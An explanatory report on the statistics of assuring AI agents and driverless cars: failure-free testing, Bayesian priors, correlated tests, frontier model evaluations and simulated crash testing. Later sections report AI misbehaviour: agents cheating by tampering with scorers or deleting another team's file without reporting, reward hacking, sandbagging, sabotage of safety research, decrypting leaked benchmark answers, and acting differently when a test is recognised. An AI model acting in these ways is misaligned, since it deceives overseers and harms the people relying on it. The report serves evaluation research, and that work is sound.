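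| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Show that cars 20% safer than people are safer, with an even chance of success | 5 billion | 225 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 518 years |
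| Show that cars 5% safer than people are safer, with an 80% chance of success | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

In 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and cars 20% safer would cause about 99. Over a shorter distance, chance could easily hide that difference. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because the human rate is itself an estimate, it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and people underreport injuries and minor crashes.

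When the study appeared, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Fleets have since driven much further, but a constant failure rate remains a doubtful assumption because developers keep changing the software. The study also uses only the miles driven as evidence. An engineer who has examined the car's design and its emergency braking presumably knows something about its safety before the first mile, and so could in principle need fewer miles.

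### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge in the prior, but a complete prior needs a weight for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify so many numbers, and the conclusion from a failure-free test depends heavily on them. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that she can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

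Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based protection system was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence showed it met this target. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the station also had a simpler hardware system. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the stricter figure justified treating the looser one as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when that inference is valid.

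Suppose that, before any testing, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. In the remaining 1% of cases, it could fail every time, so her worst-case probability of a failure on the next demand is slightly above 1%. After 50 demands without a failure, that probability drops to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that always fails would have failed by then. However many more failure-free demands follow, it never falls below the 1 in 2,000 she started with.

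*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to confidence bounds. Suppose the developer of the email agent wants 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and she states no other belief about it.

In the worst case, all of the 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000. It could sit anywhere from zero to that rate, but a clean run is least likely at the top of the range, so it gives the least support to a low failure rate there. The remaining 10% lies somewhere above 1 in 100,000. Any part of it below 1 in 10,000 would count in favour of the claim, so the worst case puts all of it above 1 in 10,000. It belongs just above that rate, because a bad system is most likely to produce a clean run if it is only slightly bad.

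The worst-case prior thus has only two points. After n clean tests, the confidence in the claim is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

For 95% confidence, the good explanation must be 19 times as probable as the bad one. It starts out 9 times as probable, and each clean test multiplies this ratio by about 1.00009. Solving 9 × 1.00009^n = 19 gives about 8,300 tests, compared with about 30,000 under the 3/n rule.

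Most of the assessor's final confidence comes from the prior. The 8,300 tests raise it only from 90% to 95%, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would still pass them all 44% of the time. With a prior confidence of 50%, the developer would need about 32,700 failure-free tests, and with 10%, about 57,100. Conservative reasoning from either of these weaker priors therefore requires more tests than the 30,000 needed under the 3/n rule.

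Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure is 275 million.

Failures greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. After one death, supporting a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles with an equally weighted prior, but 3.9 billion with the conservative prior, even at 90% prior confidence. The conservative prior assumes that a good car would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad. A prior that is conservative for the confidence bound can also understate the chance of failure on the next mile, so an assessor has to derive the worst-case prior again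 for each measure.

### Where the prior could come from

The method reduces the testing needed only if the assessor's 90% prior confidence rests on some other kind of evidence. With testing alone, she would need about 230,000 failure-free tests to be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, which is far more than she needed for the weaker claim. She also cannot count the same tests twice, once for the prior and again for the result.

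A developer's earlier products are one possible source of evidence. If the last n systems all met the target and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row would give 90%. But each of the eight must have achieved a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which only a very long record of use could establish. The new system must also be similar to them, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity between programs. This problem is at least as serious for AI models, because a new version may differ from the last in training data, size and tools.

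Better evidence may come from the conventional parts of the system. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a car's safety monitor, a relatively simple program that can stop the car when the learned part makes a mistake. Engineers can check such a program by established methods and look at how often similar checked programs later turned out to have faults. They could also add failure-free runs in simulation, as far as they trust the simulator.

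The email agent's developer could rely in the same way on code that enforces a list of approved addresses. The developer could then reasonably be highly confident that the agent will never write to an outsider. But the code cannot check whether the user wanted a particular message to go to a particular colleague, so it doesn't justify the same confidence about unauthorised mail to approved addresses. For failures that only the model itself can avoid, 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower seems very hard to justify at present. The developer then has to use the 3/n rule, or a conservative calculation that starts from a weak prior and needs even more tests.

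### Tests that are not independent

The calculations so far assume independent tests, but AI evaluations often violate this assumption. Suppose a developer tests the email agent on 100 inboxes with 100 tasks in each. If failures depend mainly on the inbox, for example because the agent misreads one company's labels for confidential mail, the 10,000 tasks provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

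Published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero failure rates reported by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty, in its Gemini report. None of these counts can simply serve as n in the 3/n rule. When 0% is reported without the number of tests, it may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

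Some kinds of dependence are harmless. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that standard bounds do not directly apply to language-model agents, because each step depends on the steps before it. A developer can avoid this problem by counting each whole task as one test, provided the agent carries no memory from one task to the next. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* observes that models' failures cluster in certain kinds of question. This clustering does not matter if the developer draws each test at random from real use, because the clusters then appear as often in the tests as in service. Dependence becomes a problem when the developer writes a few scenarios and generates thousands of variations on them.

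An assessor often cannot be sure whether her tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this uncertainty in their calculation. Their model has two unknowns, the chance x that any given test fails and the chance λ that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if λ equals x, while successes and failures come in streaks if λ is larger. If λ is 1, the first result repeats forever, so a system with an x of 0.1 has a 90% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

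Real tests can come close to this extreme. A faulty grading program might mark every answer correct, or the test generator might never produce the kind of message that confuses the agent. In either case, clean results after the first add no further evidence.

The email agent's case illustrates the effect. The assessor still has 90% prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and wants 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000. Now she also thinks there is some chance that the results come in streaks. The worst case assigns this doubt to a bad agent whose tests all repeat the first result. Her confidence then develops as follows:

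| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 8,300 | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 87% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A 1% doubt has little effect at first and raises the number of tests needed for 95% confidence from 8,300 to about 10,100. With a 5% doubt, her confidence never gets past 93%, so no amount of clean testing is enough. She would have to find out more about the agent or the tests before continuing. Bounds at a fixed level of confidence can be just as sensitive to doubt. In an example from Salako and Zhao's companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a doubt of 0.35% moves the 99% bound after 100,000 clean tests from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 10.

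The seemingly paradoxical fall in confidence after more good results happens because the worst case assumes that a good agent fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 tasks. Such an agent would almost certainly fail at least once in a million tasks. But if the tests merely repeat the first result, one success guarantees a clean run of any length. A longer clean run therefore makes it relatively more probable that something is wrong with the tests.

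The collapse in the last row of the table is partly a product of extreme caution. The worst-case prior leaves out the possibility that the agent is much better than 1 in 100,000, because the assessor never claimed it. Salako and Zhao show that if she can justify some confidence that the system has no faults at all, clean tests no longer reduce her confidence, which still levels off below certainty. That belief is plausible for a simple reactor protection system. They do not expect it to hold for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning, and it is no more plausible for an email agent. An assessor who sees a million clean results from a learned system therefore still has good reason to inspect the grader.

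A few failures can help an assessor become confident in an AI agent. Even one failure among many successes rules out the possibility that every test simply repeats the first result. With enough failure-free tests afterward, her confidence can approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number needed. But if the failures are isolated and she had thought streaks at least as likely as the agent meeting its target, her worst-case confidence stays at zero however many more tests she runs.

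Testers can check the grader without waiting for a real failure by inserting records of tasks that an agent plainly got wrong and seeing whether the grader reports them. It is harder to find out whether the test generator leaves out an important kind of message, because someone has to think of that kind first.

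## Evaluations of models before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most tests of these models before release, known as evaluations, look for particular abilities and habits that would make release dangerous, or measure skill at particular kinds of work. They don't estimate how often a model will fail in use, because nobody can list everything that people will ask of it.

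### How developers test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but it becomes less useful once the answers are public. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model could find them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

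Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the outside world. They give the model tools and a goal, and a program or a second model grades the result. NIST explains that training can reward a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. A model may exploit loopholes in an evaluation in the same way, which can make its grade wrong.

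In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. The security company Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November 2026 competition, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even the lowest of these rates gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 attempts at a 0.3% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

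Some developers also give outside bodies early access to a model. These bodies include METR, a non-profit research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the British government.

### One system card

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted customers. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The table lists some of the tests.

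| Test | Who did it | Extent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated virology tests | Anthropic, using tests from outside firms | Two long tasks and a set of questions | 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable; 0.58 on the questions, where experts averaged 0.22 |
| Red teaming in biology and chemistry | A panel of specialists | Each rated the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 from the biologists; one chemist gave 0 and two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert |
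| Planning a defence against an engineered crop disease | Five biologists paired with specialists in language models | 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
| CoBench, a test on past engineering problems | Anthropic | Problems its engineers had really solved | Slightly below Claude Opus 5, an earlier model |
| AI research tasks | METR | 10 business days of access | Generally better than public models, but below expert level on the two tasks needing most judgement |
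| Monitoring of staff use | Anthropic | The period before release | The model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses |

Anthropic concluded that the model might help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and kept its existing safeguards against that risk. It also concluded that the model could not replace Anthropic's research staff or the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour "low", up from "very low" in earlier assessments, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

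Test scores contributed only modestly to some of these conclusions. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on this model. The most important evidence on whether the model could replace researchers was the researchers' own experience of working with it. Anthropic did state a standard for CoBench. It expected a model that could replace its staff to score at least 85%, and this model scored lower.

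Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card in November, objects that the biology results were reported without clearly stating what higher result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that repeating the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for another recent model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision about biology but not with the one about automated AI research. Makers of jet engines know the pass criteria before they start the engine. Without such criteria, it is hard to tell whether the evidence led to the decision.

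METR ran three sets of tasks itself in the September tests, but its assessment drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It did not aim to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The terms of external reviews can also limit what outsiders may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of another Anthropic document for METR, using only the document itself. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding external testing, amid doubts about the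 state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Abilities and tendencies

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. For the email agent, a test of ability might check whether it can find a confidential contract in an inbox and send it to a stranger. A test of tendency would measure how often it does so when nobody has told it to.

Testing for an ability requires different methods from testing for a tendency. Testers of an ability want the model's best performance, so they may use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. They can try many prompts and keep the best result. Testers of a tendency need the version that people will use, under realistic conditions, and they have to count every run. The operational profile matters much more for a tendency, because a model may show it in one kind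 of situation but not in another.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant in simulated scenarios set inside an AI company. In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. The institute cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

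If a model cannot do something, it hardly matters whether it would tend to do it, so evidence of inability is valuable. But this evidence becomes outdated as models improve. Mythos 5.1, for example, was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Developers of such models have to rely more on tests of tendency, which are harder to make representative than tests of ability.

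### When testers fail to find an ability

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that these testers did not bring it out with the prompts, tools, time and budget they had. Anthropic describes elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, as challenging and error-prone in biology, even for researchers with long experience of language models. Users who knew how to challenge the model's suggestions caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward.

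The worth of a failed attempt depends on how likely it was to succeed if the ability existed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that her team would find it 60% of the time if it did. When the team finds nothing, the chance falls only to 29%:

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

If the team would have found the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by trying their methods on a model known to have a similar ability. Ten failures by one team using the same methods provide much less evidence than ten independent failures, because whatever made the first attempt fail probably made the others fail too.

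The tested version can also differ from the released one. The helpful-only version in Anthropic's biology exercises still refused occasionally, and the company suspected its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the final model. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that UK AISI found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first reviewed and the final one. Safeguards can also interfere with testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker fallback model was answering. On one benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

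Outsiders may also lack the developer's resources. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline scores depended on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. An outside team may therefore get a lower score for the same model because it has fewer resources.

A model may even perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which language models did worse on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect it.

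### Error bars on a score

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its random error, is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 72% to 88%. Another model that scores 84% on the same benchmark may be no better. Comparing the two models question by question is usually more precise than comparing their intervals, because both were tested on the same easy and hard questions.

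Clustering weakens the evidence from a score, just as it weakens the evidence from a failure-free run. If answers within a cluster of m questions, such as several about one document, have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × r). For clusters of five and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is about 1.7, and the interval widens to between 66% and 94%.

Asking each question several times reduces the error from random sampling of answers, but it doesn't add new questions. Whether that matters depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

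Suppose the model always answers half of the 100 questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the others. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%. The table shows how precisely testers could estimate each kind of accuracy, if the questions are a random sample from the wider population:

| Answers per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
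| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

Repeating each question enough times shrinks the error from variation in the model's answers towards zero. The error from the choice of questions never falls below 2 points, because another set of 100 questions would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. A developer who asks every question 100 times and treats the 10,000 answers as independent would report an error of 0.4 points, which is five times too small for a claim about the wider population of questions.

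Keller and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions in a statistical model, and they used generalized linear mixed models to do so. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst estimates the distribution of difficulties from the data. In simulations and in tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy and measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. It also showed how much of the variation came from the questions and how much from inconsistent answers.

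Anthropic's index of general ability combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Opus 5 scores 160.7 (95% interval 157.4 to 167.1). The intervals come from recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They reflect how much the score depends on which of the existing benchmarks are included, but not how far all of them differ from real work.

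Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so a narrow uncertainty interval around a score on short English emails does not show how well a model handles long email threads in Polish.

### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

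The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
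| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it could explain many of the smaller gaps. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. More repeats would narrow this interval only to a limited extent, because there are just 25 scenarios.

Like other fault-finding tests, the benchmark does not estimate how often a model will cheat in use, because its scenarios presumably offer a shortcut much more often than ordinary work does. Suppose the email agent runs on a model that takes 4.1% of such shortcuts. If 1 task in 50 offers one, the agent cheats about 8 times in 10,000 tasks, and if 1 task in 1,000 does, about 0.4 times. Only the second rate would meet the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks. The tracker cannot show what share of tasks offer a shortcut, because that depends on the users.

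Results also vary between sets of scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In Gray Swan's results, the two models were level. Instructions can also have unexpected effects. In one set of results in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

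Graders miss some cheating too. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared an AI monitor with a check for suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one more. If the two methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the true total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. But both methods could miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score, and METR warned that its count might be a significant underestimate.

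A high rate of cheating is still useful information because it shows that a model will take certain kinds of shortcuts when they are available. A buyer should expect more of this from Gemini 3.8 Flash than from GPT-6.2 Astra on similar tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) goes further, quoting the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Faisal cites some support in Anthropic's research from August, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. The reverse inference is weaker, since a model that rarely cheats may fail in other ways. The newest Gemini models had middling scores for cheating but were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to take over an agent.

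### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, where remarks such as "this is probably a test" are easy to count. They can also give the model a scenario and ask whether it is an evaluation or real use. Souly and colleagues studied how well and how readily models make this distinction. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, which may show signs of awareness that never appear in its text.

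In January 2026 the evaluation company Apollo Research tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misbehaviour, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. But the possibility that it was being tested appeared so often in the model's reasoning that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

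Anthropic used the internal method on Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of its behaviour, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the wording leaves the true prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

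### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being evaluated caused a model to take fewer covert actions. Tests of such a model would understate how often it acts covertly when it doesn't think it is being evaluated.

peralice told Claude models that an environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Without this line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and with it in 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. A drop by a factor of five is nonetheless large, and it appeared between two successive versions of a model.

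Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7 describes research from 2026 in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team placed Gemini in artificial scenarios. Recognising a scenario as artificial did not reliably improve the model's behaviour. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. Awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction, and a tester cannot correct for it without measuring it.

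Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals associated with awareness of being evaluated and watch what changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model still misbehaved less often overall than two earlier models with unaltered signals. This is fairly reassuring about that model, as long as the researchers had found the right signals.

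### Why awareness undermines the statistics

The calculations for failure-free runs assume that a system fails as often in a test as it would in the same situation in use. This holds for a bridge or an ordinary program once the tester has reproduced the relevant conditions. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, being tested is itself a relevant condition, and one that is usually absent in use.

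If Fable 5.2's two rates held generally, and the model recognised every test and never suspected one in real use, testers would measure 7% when the rate in use was 34%. A larger test would make the 7% estimate more precise but no closer to 34%.

A tester might discard the affected runs. If an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no failures, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, and removing 43% of the transcripts raises that bound only to about 0.5%. However, the remaining transcripts may not be typical. Scenarios with an obvious opportunity for serious misbehaviour probably look most like tests, so discarding them would remove many of the situations the audit was meant to cover.

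A model can make the opposite mistake in real use and take a real situation for an exercise. If it treats exercises as puzzles in which anything is allowed, as Gemini sometimes did, it could cause harm that tests with obviously real stakes would not reveal.

### More realistic tests

Testers usually respond by making tests look more like real use. They can add plausible file names, longer histories and ordinary interruptions, then check whether the model shows fewer signs of knowing it is being tested. However, Brazilek and Ornament discuss a model that always behaves as though someone might be testing it and misbehaves only when it is sure that its situation is real. Removing artificial details would not expose this model. They propose making real use resemble evaluations instead, and were still seeking comments on the idea in November 2026. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know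 so much about how we train*, suggests leaving details of specific evaluations out of the training data, but acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument so far.

Tests can also come from real traffic, meaning records of what people have asked a system to do. CoBench is a partial example. Anthropic gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Because the material is real, a model has less to recognise as artificial. But CoBench measures an ability and covers the work of one company's engineers.

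Building a test of tendencies from recorded traffic is harder. A developer could replay old requests to a new email agent, but once the agent sends a message its predecessor did not, the record contains no reply to it. Someone has to invent one, which makes the test partly artificial again. Old traffic also shows only what people asked of the old system, and they may ask more of a better one.

Field tests use real people, so the replies are not invented. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot, NIST combined model testing with red teaming and field testing. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the field tests show how systems behave in realistic scenarios with human users. Field tests can reveal effects that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but using people is slower and more expensive than generating tasks with a program.

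### Measuring the effect of awareness

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, that belief does not distort the results. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance and asks developers to report it. Developers could run the same scenarios with and without cues that indicate a test, or with the model's internal signals of test awareness suppressed, and publish the difference for each kind of failure.

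Telling a model that it is in a benchmark may confirm what it already suspects, but a model that isn't told doesn't necessarily believe the situation is real. Fable 5.2's 34% may therefore already be lower than its rate in use. Suppressing internal signals comes closer to the right comparison, but it can also change other behaviour.

The comparison also needs many runs. If a model fails in 5 of 100 runs with the cue and 5 of 100 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates extends about 6 percentage points on either side of zero, so the true rate without the cue could be more than double the rate with it. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, 100 runs with the cue and 100 without it would probably show no failures, whatever the effect of awareness.

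## Simulated and accelerated tests for rare failures

Most ordinary tests cover situations where nothing goes wrong. If an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, a tester has to run about 100,000 tasks to see each failure. She can learn more from each test by concentrating on dangerous situations, extrapolating from near-failures or replaying real use. With any of these methods, she assumes that a simulator, or a curve fitted to the results, resembles what will happen after release.

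### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, then reweight the results to correct for it. Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 1,000, and a driverless car crashes on 2% of those trips and on no others. Its crash rate is 2 in 100,000 trips. A tester who simulates 10,000 ordinary trips will probably see no crash at all, so she puts a cut-in into half of them:

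1. She runs 5,000 trips with a cut-in and 5,000 without, and sees 100 crashes, all after cut-ins.
2. She gives each trip a weight, which is its frequency in real traffic divided by its frequency in the test. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 for a trip with a cut-in and 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 for any other.
3. She adds up the weights of the crashes and divides by the number of trips: 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

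With 100 crashes, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million trips for the same precision, or 500 times as many.

The weights depend on how often the tester thinks cut-ins occur. If they really occur on 3 trips in 1,000, the true crash rate is 6 in 100,000 and her estimate is only a third of that, however many trips she simulates.

Leaving a situation out of the simulator causes a similar error. Suppose that on 1 trip in 10,000 a lorry drops its load in front of the car, and the car crashes half the time. This adds 5 crashes per 100,000 trips, raising the true rate from 2 to 7, but a simulator without falling loads still gives 2.

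Testers can also leave out a situation that the simulator does contain. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends drawing part of the test from the ordinary mix as a precaution. In the example, that part is the 5,000 trips without a cut-in. If one of them ended in a crash, its large weight would raise the estimate from 2 to 22 in 100,000. The tester would know she had missed something but would need many more trips to find out how much it mattered.

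### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

Real traffic is harder to reweight than a single cut-in, because many vehicles make new choices several times a second and almost all of those choices are harmless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated vehicle should do something dangerous. They discarded the harmless moments from the training data (99.3% of the data in one experiment). The surrounding vehicles otherwise drove as people did in recordings of real traffic. The researchers weighted each test by the probability of its manoeuvres in natural traffic divided by their probability in the more dangerous simulated traffic.

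On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the hostile traffic raised the simulated car's crash rate from about 1.6 in 10 million tests to 3.2 in 1,000. After the hostile-traffic results were reweighted, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, it took about 940 times fewer.

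One version of the training produced a crash rate that was too low. The network earned a higher reward when the crash estimates varied less, and it could reduce the variation by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by collecting the training data with a rule that the network could not change.

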